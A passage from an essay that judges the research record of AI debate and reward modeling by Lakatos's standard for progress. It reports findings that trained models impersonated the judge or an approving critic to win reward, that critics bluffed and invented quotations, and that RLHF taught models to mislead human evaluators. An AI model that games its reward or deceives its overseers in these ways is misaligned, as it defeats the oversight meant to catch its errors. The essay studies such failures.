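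| The comparison | The method beats the best plain baseline, using the same models | Scores rise only because the models got better |
| The next task | Harder, or with a wider gap between judge and model | Easier |
| The response to failure | A fix that also predicts something else, which turns out to be true | A new condition that only explains the failure |

A paper's headline comparison often leaves out the strongest simple baseline. For Jiang and colleagues' cooperative method, that baseline was the stronger adviser's first answer rather than debate. A reader should ask what the same models and judge could have done without the method, given the same resources.

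Better models are easily mistaken for a better supervision method. Suppose a judge using debate scored 61% with 2024 models and 81% with 2026 models, while the same judge without debate scored 60% and 80%. Debate added one point in both years, so the 20-point gain came from the models. If the judge without debate had reached only 72% in 2026, debate's contribution would have grown from one point to nine.

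The record should also include the tasks on which a method failed, because the number of tasks tried affects how much a success means. Lakatos admitted that a brilliant group with rich backers might succeed in advancing any programme, however fantastic, and some AI labs fit that description. If a lab tests a useless method on 20 independent benchmarks and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20, the probability of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

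Moving to an easier task can be reasonable. A team may go back to short proofs to find out why debate failed on long ones, and then return to the long ones. The move is a bad sign when the team stays with short proofs and says they were its goal all along.

### How often researchers commit themselves in advance

The first row of the sheet depends on researchers stating their conditions beforehand, ideally by preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. Nobody seems to have good figures on how common this is in alignment research. In July 2026, Navaie reported a preregistered pilot study of ten alignment papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, but did not record whether the ten papers were themselves preregistered.

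The closest thing the study measured was complete reporting, which one of the ten papers achieved. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 40.4%, so the practice could be very rare or fairly common. None of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim, but the upper limit for that rate is still about 28% (3.84 / (10 + 3.84)). One person did all the scoring, and the sample had no category for debate or amplification.

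Navaie also audited eight well-known papers, including the 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues on learning from human preferences. All eight scored 0 out of 2 for full reporting, and one way to earn a higher score is to specify the main outcomes in advance. But Navaie did not choose the papers at random, and a paper could score 0 for other reasons, such as leaving out its funding or failed experiments. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how many papers in the field are preregistered. At most, they are a reason to check whether a paper had a dated plan instead of assuming it did.

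Navaie's proposed standards would require preregistration or an analysis plan only for results meant to steer research agendas. Researchers doing exploratory work would instead have to label their conjectures clearly, record their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. This seems right, since a team still finding out whether debaters can be trained at all can't be expected to know what a good score would be.

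### Scoring one forecast

In a 2025 online discussion, Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, agreed that debate didn't work yet. But he thought it more likely than not that "we" would show decent results in some language-model domain, possibly a toy one, by the end of the year. He suspected that model capability was the main bottleneck, and perhaps the only one.

This prediction does well on the first row of the sheet because it has a date and a rough probability, which is more than most research agendas include. But "decent" has no number attached, and "we" could mean Shah's team or the whole field. Shah said in the same discussion that the theory of debate depends on behaviour that only training produces, so an experiment with untrained debaters presumably wouldn't count. A fair reading is that, by 31 December 2025, somebody would use debate to train language models and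 get a model that does better on at least one task than any the same judge could produce without debate.

Two of that year's experiments, by Recchia and colleagues on human judges and by Gho and colleagues on market making, trained no debaters. The result that most clearly matches the forecast came out in August 2026, when Kenton and colleagues reported that debate training reduced reward hacking. The forecast result therefore seems to have come about eight months late, unless the team had an unpublished one in 2025.

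A late success can still be good evidence. Suppose a reader in early 2025 thought debate's weak record was equally likely to come from models that weren't capable enough or from a deeper flaw in the method.

| What happens | Chance if models were the problem | Chance if the method is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Good result in 2025 | 60% | 20% |
| Good result by August 2026, but not in 2025 | 25% | 10% |
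| Neither | 15% | 70% |

If the models were the problem, the chance of having no result by the end of 2025 was 40%. If the method was flawed, it was 80%. Seeing no result by then therefore lowers the chance that the models were the problem from a half to a third. For the August result, the two figures are 25% and 10%, which raises that chance from a half to about 71%. But if a reader thinks a flawed method would have produced the August result just as often, because any critic would have helped, the second figure also becomes 25% and the chance stays at a half. This is why Lakatos wanted to know what rivals would have predicted.

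Shah's explanation also needs care when applied to the second row, because "the models weren't capable enough" can excuse any failure. If the method succeeds with better models, the success may be due to the models rather than the method. Researchers could test the explanation by running one protocol on older and newer models, with and without debate, and checking whether the gap between the two conditions is wider on the newer models.

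Shah allowed for a toy domain, which is fair enough for a method at this stage. Lakatos wrote that "one must treat budding programmes leniently". The next forecast should be about something harder than a toy domain.

### How long to wait

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made the most damaging objection to Lakatos's standard in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave. A programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover, so without a time limit, researchers could continue with it indefinitely and never violate the standard. But any limit seems arbitrary, since, as Feyerabend asks, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

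Two historical cases support Feyerabend. If the Earth moves round the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, and astronomers didn't detect the shift until 1838. The second case is more embarrassing because it comes from Lakatos's own circle. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the environmental programme for explaining group differences in IQ was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large rises in IQ scores between generations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme overtook the hereditarian one.

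Lakatos replied that he was appraising research programmes, not advising scientists. In his view, scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its failures. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

The problem is less serious for a funder, who doesn't need a rule for when a programme is finished and only has to decide what to fund when a grant runs out. The researchers can propose the forecast dates themselves, as Shah did. A missed date is a reason to ask for a new forecast and perhaps to move some of the money, though it doesn't prove that the method is hopeless. After three missed forecasts in a row, it may be sensible to keep two people on an agenda, but keeping forty on it needs a better argument than that the work will take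 a little longer.

### Systems that don't exist yet

Supervision researchers worry most about models that are much more capable than their judges and may be trying to deceive them. Researchers can't test a method on such a model until one exists, so good results on today's models might not mean much.

Researchers can at least imitate the gap by using a weaker judge or hiding information from the judge, then check whether the method keeps working as the gap widens. A supporter who understands the method should be able to predict when it will stop working. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, debate gave the weakest judge no measurable help, so a wider gap does not always mean a larger benefit. Researchers can also train one debater to mislead, then predict how often the other will expose it.

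Drawing conclusions from these tests still requires an assumption that no experiment can establish. Lakatos told Karl Popper, the philosopher whose work he was building on, that passing severe tests doesn't by itself show that a theory is near the truth. That inference needs an extra assumption, and so does Lakatos's own standard. For a supervision method, the assumption would be that a method that has worked over every gap so far will also work over the next. A model that learns to hold back during training could break the pattern without any warning in the data. A progressive record is therefore a much better argument for funding more research than for trusting the method with a dangerous system.

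### Methods that simply work

Engineers might object that they don't need surprising predictions. A method that reliably produces better models is a success, even if everyone expected it to work.

This is right wherever people can see the results. A developer whose customers can tell good code from bad doesn't need to ask whether the training method meets Lakatos's standard for progress. But the proposals here are for work that people can't check, such as a long proof with no certificate. Anyone who says a method "works" there is making a prediction about cases nobody has examined.

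Lakatos also had a way to judge programmes that make no empirical predictions, which he applied to the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap had set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. Each problem he solved led to smaller ones, and in Lakatos's view he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted that researchers might end up with a different problem if it was more important than the original, but he objected when they were solving only problems they had created along the way. A team working on debate could spend years publishing sound papers on how to keep training stable on logic puzzles without getting any closer to a judge who can rely on the verdict about page 140.

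Engineering and prediction can also go together. The discussion in which Shah made his forecast includes a hypothetical example about MONA, a training method that gives a model no reward for a step's later effects. Ordinary training might teach a coding model to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. The developers don't notice, and when bugs turn up months later, they blame bad luck. A supporter of MONA could predict in advance that code from a model trained with MONA would cause fewer of these bugs. The developers could check this against their own bug reports, without having to know beforehand which shortcuts the ordinary model had learned.

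## Judging the record of debate

Debate has the longest record of the 2018 proposals, so it gives the scoring sheet plenty to work on.

### Six pixels and a fixed judge

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. One debater argued for the correct digit, the other argued for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When shown four random pixels instead, the judge could identify only 48.2% of digits.

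"AI safety via debate" also reports a version of the experiment in which the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The theory of why debate should work relies on each side committing to a claim at the start, which gives a reason to expect this drop. The result is therefore some evidence for the theory.

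The comparison with random pixels is much less impressive, since almost any helper who can see the picture should beat them. A later version of the experiment, posted online, added the obvious comparison, a single agent that reveals whichever parts of the image support its own answer. When the judge had learned from random samples and then stopped learning, this agent's answers became less accurate the harder it searched, because it found misleading patches. Debate stayed accurate, but it never beat a plain average of the judge's guesses over random samples by more than 2.9 points. When the judge learned from the games and could see which digit the agent claimed, the single agent scored 94.4% on handwritten digits and the best version of debate scored 94.1%. In this game, adding an opponent therefore helped mainly when the judge couldn't keep learning.

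### Arguing about stories

Irving and colleagues had also planned experiments with people. Nobody could hire debaters with superhuman skill, so they suggested using greater knowledge as a substitute, by giving debaters information that the judge couldn't see. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), a group based mainly at New York University, tested this with hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. People who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, but reading both arguments didn't make judges more accurate.

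The group then added counter-arguments, because a single exchange might have been too short. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 16 judges access to the story and up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

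These results are weaker evidence against debate than the titles suggest. Even the judges who saw no arguments got the passages the writers had picked as evidence, and the group already knew that such passages helped. The experiment therefore tested only whether arguments help judges who already have well-chosen evidence. The judges could also read some of the story themselves, and no writer faced a live opponent.

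The next version, tested in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed all of this. Most of the debaters came from the university's debate team. They argued about a story until the judge had heard enough, and the judge saw only the short passages they quoted from it. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, which here means questioning a single adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

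Hiding the story from the judge makes it easier for debate to help, because a judge who hasn't read it has more to gain. A sceptic could therefore say that the researchers moved to an easier task after a failure, which is a warning sign on the scoring sheet. But Irving and colleagues had proposed this kind of design in 2018, before anything had failed, and researchers later returned to tasks where the judge sees everything.

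When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate was no better than consultancy. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 wasn't skilled enough. That explanation is weak by itself because it would fit any failure, but their analysis of the judges' mistakes led them to predict that debate would become more accurate, and consultancy less accurate, as skill increased. In 46% of the mistakes after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52% of the mistakes after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do more effectively.

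Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this pattern with language models. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. These are the scores of judges who couldn't see the story, with the most persuasive debaters:

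| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The best prediction in debate's record is probably that an opponent would reverse the effect of persuasiveness, so that more persuasive debaters would fool fewer judges. Most people would expect a more persuasive liar to fool more judges, and that happened under consultancy, where there is no opponent. With an opponent, the effect reversed as debate's supporters had predicted. The setting favoured debate, though, because a tool showed the judge which quotations came from the story, so debaters couldn't pass off invented evidence as real.

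### When nothing is hidden

The mathematician judging a long proof has every page but lacks the skill and time to check it, so experiments that hide a story from the judge reveal little about his problem. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tried to fill this gap with nine tasks. In three, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model.

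Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but the researchers called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A more demanding test compared debate with a judge that answered the question directly. On tasks with a hidden text, debate beat a judge that couldn't read the text, but not one that could. On tasks with nothing hidden, debate had a small advantage or none. The researchers wrote that a significant advantage over direct answering would have been strong evidence for debate, and that they had not found one.

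The results were more encouraging when the researchers let the model choose its own answer, as it would in training, instead of assigning one. Under consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen a right or a wrong answer. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at noticing wrong choices but doubted right ones slightly more often.

Kenton and colleagues also found weaker support for the prediction about persuasive debaters. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, but the gain was smaller than in earlier work. An online replication found that the pattern seen with texts hidden from the judge didn't extend to tasks where the judge was only worse at reasoning than the debaters. This prediction, debate's best, may therefore hold only when debaters know something the judge doesn't.

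The researchers offered two explanations for the disappointing results. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, and developers had trained the judge models to answer questions directly rather than assess arguments. Both explanations can be tested. If the first is right, training debaters to win should reveal a benefit that these experiments missed.

### Two repairs to the theory

Meanwhile, theorists were fixing two known weaknesses of the original theory. An honest debater might need exponential computation, and the theory had no natural protocol for reasoning that involves chance.

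**Doubly-efficient debate**, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023, deals with both. Suppose a person could answer the question by following a procedure, given the patience to make every judgement it calls for. Alice writes out all of its steps. Bob carries out the same procedure, compares his working with hers, and points to the first step where they differ. The judge checks only that step. The protocol is called doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than the procedure itself takes, and the judge makes only a few judgements however long the procedure is. It also covers procedures that involve chance, as long as small errors in the estimated odds don't change the answer much.

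The main assumption is that such a procedure exists, that both models know it, and that it is short enough for them to carry out. If so, the theory predicts that an honest debater can beat a liar that has vastly more computing power. The experiments in this section don't test this prediction, because their debaters are roughly equal in strength.

If Alice can choose how to break up the question, Bob may be unable to redo her work, and she can present an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. In **prover-estimator debate**, which the same three theorists proposed in 2025, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

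In the earlier example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime because none of 1,000 ranges contains a divisor. One range does, but nobody can tell which. Bob gives each of her 1,000 statements a 99.9% chance of being true, so he expects one to be false (1,000 × 0.1%), which is correct. Since Alice doesn't know where the divisor is, she can't reliably say whether any particular estimate is too high or too low. But her conclusion follows only if all 1,000 statements are true, and Bob's estimates show that this isn't safe to assume.

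The repair relies on an assumption that theorists call stability. A true claim can win only if it has an argument whose conclusion survives small changes to the probabilities of its parts. This suits a conclusion with many independent sources of support, but not a typical mathematical proof, where a single bad line can invalidate the whole argument. So even if the repair works as intended, it may do little for a mathematician worried about an error on page 140 of a proof.

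Neither repair gets credit for solving the problem it was built to solve. But prover-estimator debate also predicts that, with suitable rewards, trained models will stop gaining from arguments too tangled to refute. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on the full protocol, using reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They report that it failed, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

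One failure doesn't refute the theory, because training may have missed a good strategy. This is the general worry behind the learnability theory of November 2026. But a supporter who gives this explanation should say what kind of training would succeed. For now, the 2025 repair is progressive in theory but has produced no practical results.

### Training against a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, yet most early experiments used debaters that didn't learn from the verdicts. An early attempt to train them produced no significant gain in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, a gain of 4 percentage points on questions about stories the judge couldn't read, after a model practised debating against itself.

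A developer cares more about what the trained model does after the debates end than about the judge's accuracy. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues, a partly different group from the 2024 one, measured this directly. In their experiment, one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family plays two roles. As Alice, it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it writes a critique of her solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The judge is not trained during the experiment and can solve about 67% of the problems. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it.

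The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25, and training makes each more likely to do whatever earned a high score. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure results. For comparison, they trained one model on the judge's votes with no Bob, and another directly on the true answers. These were the peak accuracies on problems the models hadn't trained on:

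- judge alone: 72.6%
- debate: 74.7%
- true answers: 77.3%

Debate scored 74.7, compared with 72.6 for an unaided judge and 77.3 for perfect feedback, so it closed about 45% of the gap between them (2.1 of 4.7 points).

The 2-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to add remarks to her solutions impersonating the judge, or a critic who had approved her work. She did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method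 that keeps it near its peak is more useful than the 2-point gain alone would indicate.

The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its written response to under 50 words. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, an extra round in which Alice answers Bob's critique had made no difference. The researchers expected the round to help more with the weaker judge, which would depend more on the debaters, and it did. The weaker judge held up worst with no critic, better with a critique and best with a critique and a reply. With the reply, Alice became almost as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge with a critique alone.

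The effect of rebuttals is important for telling debate apart from plain critique. Elasky and colleagues had found no loss when they removed rebuttals from finished debates, but rebuttals did matter in training when the judge was weak enough. The transcripts are less reassuring, because Alice used many of her rebuttals to accuse Bob in capital letters. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than to the accusations.

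The main result also calls for caution. For stability, the researchers trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly may also take longer to learn how to fool a judge, so some of debate's stability could come from the slower training. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They tried two other ways of protecting the judge, showing it two solutions side by side and making Alice number her steps, and both did worse than the plain baseline. They did not compare debate with updating the judge during training, which Leike and colleagues recommended for this problem in 2018.

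### Is the word limit a rescue?

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and their length swayed the judge. Bob won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

A critic who always wins is useless, because Alice then gets the same reward whether she is right or wrong. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a right solution, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Alice's expected reward is *a* − *b* higher when she is right, and she learns mathematics from that difference. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.4, the difference is 0.5. If Alice learns to fool the judge, both chances rise towards 1 and the difference disappears. Debate adds Bob, the critic, to prevent this, but that exposes the judge to his arguments too. If Bob learns to fool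 the judge, both chances fall towards 0 and the difference disappears again.

Word limits were part of the plan for debate long before one made this experiment work, so adding one after a failure is less ad hoc than the changes Lakatos complained about. Irving and colleagues described debate as an exchange of short statements "up to a limit", and suggested keeping statements short so that no single one could manipulate the judge. The 2023 experiment with human debaters allowed 750 characters per turn. In 2024, Khan and colleagues limited their debaters to 150 words per argument, partly because model judges favour longer answers.

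The word limit also doesn't appear to have been tuned to get the desired results. Kenton and colleagues report that training and peak accuracy were similar with all three limits, although Bob became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated.

No prediction based on the 150-word limit has been confirmed yet. If the real problem is that the judge favors long answers, Bob should be able to write at length without harm when the judge doesn't favor them. Alice should then do better than she does now, because Bob could explain subtle errors properly. If 150 words are too few to explain some errors, debate should do worst on problems with flaws that take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may prevent useful criticism, but they haven't tested either prediction.

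Some evidence also suggests that length is only part of the problem. Even within the length limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" errors. Against the weakened judge, he often bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. In a separate test, the researchers gave Bob access to the truth through his reward. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. This fits poorly with the method's assumption that lies are easy to refute.

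A developer without true answers would also need some way to choose the limit. One clue is that Bob wins almost every debate, which the developer can see without those answers. But on a very hard task Alice might deserve to lose almost every debate, so Bob's win rate would not show whether he was finding real errors or winning regardless of whether she was right.

The word limit is a reasonable repair, but it hasn't yet proved fruitful. It would if a better judge allowed longer critiques and Alice's accuracy rose as a result. If every new judge needed another restriction on Bob, the limit would look much more like a rescue.

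### Honest answers from a dishonest critic

The standard of success has changed too. In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters, who could each choose which answer to defend, would end up trying to tell the truth. They wrote that "there is no adversary rewarded for fooling the human". In the 2026 experiment, Bob is such an adversary whenever Alice is right. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned from his reward to attack them anyway. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney. They say that debate would still be working correctly if he lied, because developers use only Alice's first answer.

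This is defensible, since the 2018 proposal also discarded the debate after training, but it narrows the original promise from honest debaters to honest answers. Another drawback is that one model learns both roles, so a developer who wants an honest model is also training it to bluff. The researchers checked only whether Alice's final answers were right, so the experiment couldn't show whether training as Bob affected how the model explains its answers as Alice.

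Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. When the critic had two turns, it agreed with the solver in the first and attacked the solution in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on.

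The solver's accuracy still rose, and with the weaker of two judges it rose more than it did without a critic. The arithmetic above explains how this can happen. A judge that accepts 40% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most right solutions, but it still rewards the solver more often for being right than for being wrong. The results came from a single random seed, so they illustrate the danger but don't show how common it is. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for the models, which is why the other team had restricted how much the solver could reason.

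The results of the two experiments differ less than their headlines suggest. In both, the solver improved and the critic learned to manipulate the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited the manipulation on their main task, but Wells and colleagues did not. A word limit alone probably wouldn't have solved their problem, because a critic needs very few words to be harsh and to change sides at the last moment.

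### People change their minds, models mostly don't

Every judge in these training experiments was a language model, but the 2018 proposal relied on people. The best recent evidence about human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), in which researchers asked 507 people about little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and others read a consultancy session.

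Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. This is good news for debate, but the gain somewhat overstates its advantage, because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Debate's lead in the final scores was only about 9 points. The percentages imply 92 people in one group and 80 in the other, and with groups that small, chance could produce a gap of that size.

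The October data also support using several human judges instead of one. When the researchers combined several participants' verdicts and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%.

The results for model judges were less consistent than the title implies. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 10 points when the researchers gave it beliefs beforehand, true in half the cases and false in the rest. Most of the other changes were small. The larger models also knew many of the answers before the debate, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

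Still, the result is a problem for the way Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use debate. They expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results. The October study suggests that people may be better judges of debate than models. It doesn't contradict the August result, because the August benefit appeared only during training and nobody trained the October debaters. None of these experiments combined training with human judges.

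### The verdict in December 2026

| What to look at | Debate's record | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of success | Researchers now ask for honest answers and no longer for honest debaters | Weaker than in 2018 |
| The comparison | A clear lead over a single adviser; 2 points over training on the judge alone; no test against a slower baseline or an updated judge | Mixed |
| The next task | From pixels to hidden stories, then to mathematics with nothing hidden | Good |
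| The response to failure | The predictions about skilled debaters and about training both came true in some settings; prover-estimator debate failed its first reported test with trained models | Fairly good |

As of 5 December 2026, debate is a progressive programme, but only narrowly. Its supporters attributed two disappointing results first to the debaters' lack of skill, then to their lack of training. Both explanations led to experiments that could have counted against them, and both got support. The support for training arrived later than Shah had forecast, and it rests mainly on one team, one kind of task and a gain of 2 points. This record justifies funding more experiments, but not relying on debate to supervise a dangerous model.

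Repeating the August study with two additional runs would take fairly few resources and could reverse this verdict. In one run, Alice would train without a critic but at the debaters' slower learning rate. In the other, she would face a critic that didn't learn from winning. Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest that such a critic wouldn't help. But Kenton and colleagues also cite another group, which imitated training by generating many candidate answers and keeping the best, and found that improving the critic as well added little.

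If either new run kept the judge as reliable for as long as debate did, the August result would no longer support debate in particular, because slower training or criticism in general would explain it. Debate would then have a degenerating record, consisting of a prediction about hidden stories, a theory that failed its first test with trained models, and a critic that ruins the game without a word limit. If both runs failed and debate succeeded again, ideally on a task where flaws take more than 150 words to explain, the case for debate would be much stronger than it is now.

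## Judging the record of reward modeling

Reward modeling has far more users than debate, but its record is harder to judge because it can fail in two ways, and experiments rarely test both. The reward model may predict the judge's verdicts badly, or it may predict them well when the verdicts are wrong. Most work on the basic method deals with the first problem. Recursive reward modeling, in which trained assistants help the judge, is meant to address the second, so the two versions need to be judged separately.

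### Robots, Atari and a hand that missed the ball

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the learning system. They compared the results with ordinary training on that score, a very demanding baseline. The simulated robots nearly matched it with 700 human comparisons per task. They slightly beat it with 1,400 comparisons generated automatically from the true score, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success.

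The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system beat ordinary training at the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The team also tested collecting all the feedback at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies. Fresh feedback during training prevented such failures because people could rate odd behaviour poorly when it appeared.

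More feedback doesn't help when the judge is mistaken. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls another early experiment, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The judges watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball without grasping it. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have taught the reward model to predict that mistake more accurately.

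### What became of the ten remedies

In 2018 Leike and colleagues expected five difficulties: the amount of feedback needed, unfamiliar situations, reward hacking, unacceptable accidents, and agents that fail to learn the intended behavior even when the reward is correct. Some of their ten proposed remedies are now common. Developers collect new feedback as training proceeds. They also use existing human data by pretraining on text, whereas Leike and colleagues imagined annotating every feature-length film, at an estimated cost of about $50 million. And they use natural language, another of the ten remedies, to instruct AI judges.

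Others are still used in altered forms. The 2017 system already used several reward models at once to estimate uncertainty, and researchers later found that such groups reduce reward hacking. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 debate experiment serves some of the purposes that adversarial training had in the 2018 paper. Planning with an explicit model of the world, and hard limits that block dangerous actions, have had much less influence on work on language models.

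The most common protection today, which isn't clearly on the list, is to stop a model from moving too far from where it started. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a consensus that developers should do this. Developers who set such a limit are admitting that the reward model can't be trusted everywhere, and they have to decide how far is too far.

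### Over-optimisation, measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, answered that question with a formula. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model to score well on one of the smaller models and measured how its gold score changed.

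They pushed in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The gold score R then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

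Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. R starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality, R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
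| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten answers provide most of the benefit. Going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 takes over 40 times as much work and makes the chosen answer worse, even though the small reward model scores it higher. In reinforcement learning, the entire gain is lost by the time d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, regardless of the constants.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that it held. This is the best prediction in reward modeling's record because it specified a curve, so Meehl's complaint about predictions that specify only a direction doesn't apply.

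The formula also gives the expected benefit of fresh feedback. If developers cover the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final score should rise by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up, but they didn't test the prediction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so overoptimization evidently occurs even without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, which makes the curve's exact shape less certain than its rise and fall.

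Aouad and colleagues added the number of comparisons, M. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Once log M is the smaller term, moving further from the original model no longer helps. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would then raise the limit by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues' proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset. Leike and colleagues had bet that a reward model would generalise. But Aouad and colleagues also trained real reward models, which can generalise, on up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This gives less reason to hope that much more of the same feedback will be enough.

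Neither study can test what happens when the judge is wrong, because both define the gold model's judgments as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and point to recursive reward modeling as an approach to the problem of a mistaken judge.

### Does training on approval mislead people?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training the model with RLHF made the evaluators approve its output more often but barely changed how often that output was correct.

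| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
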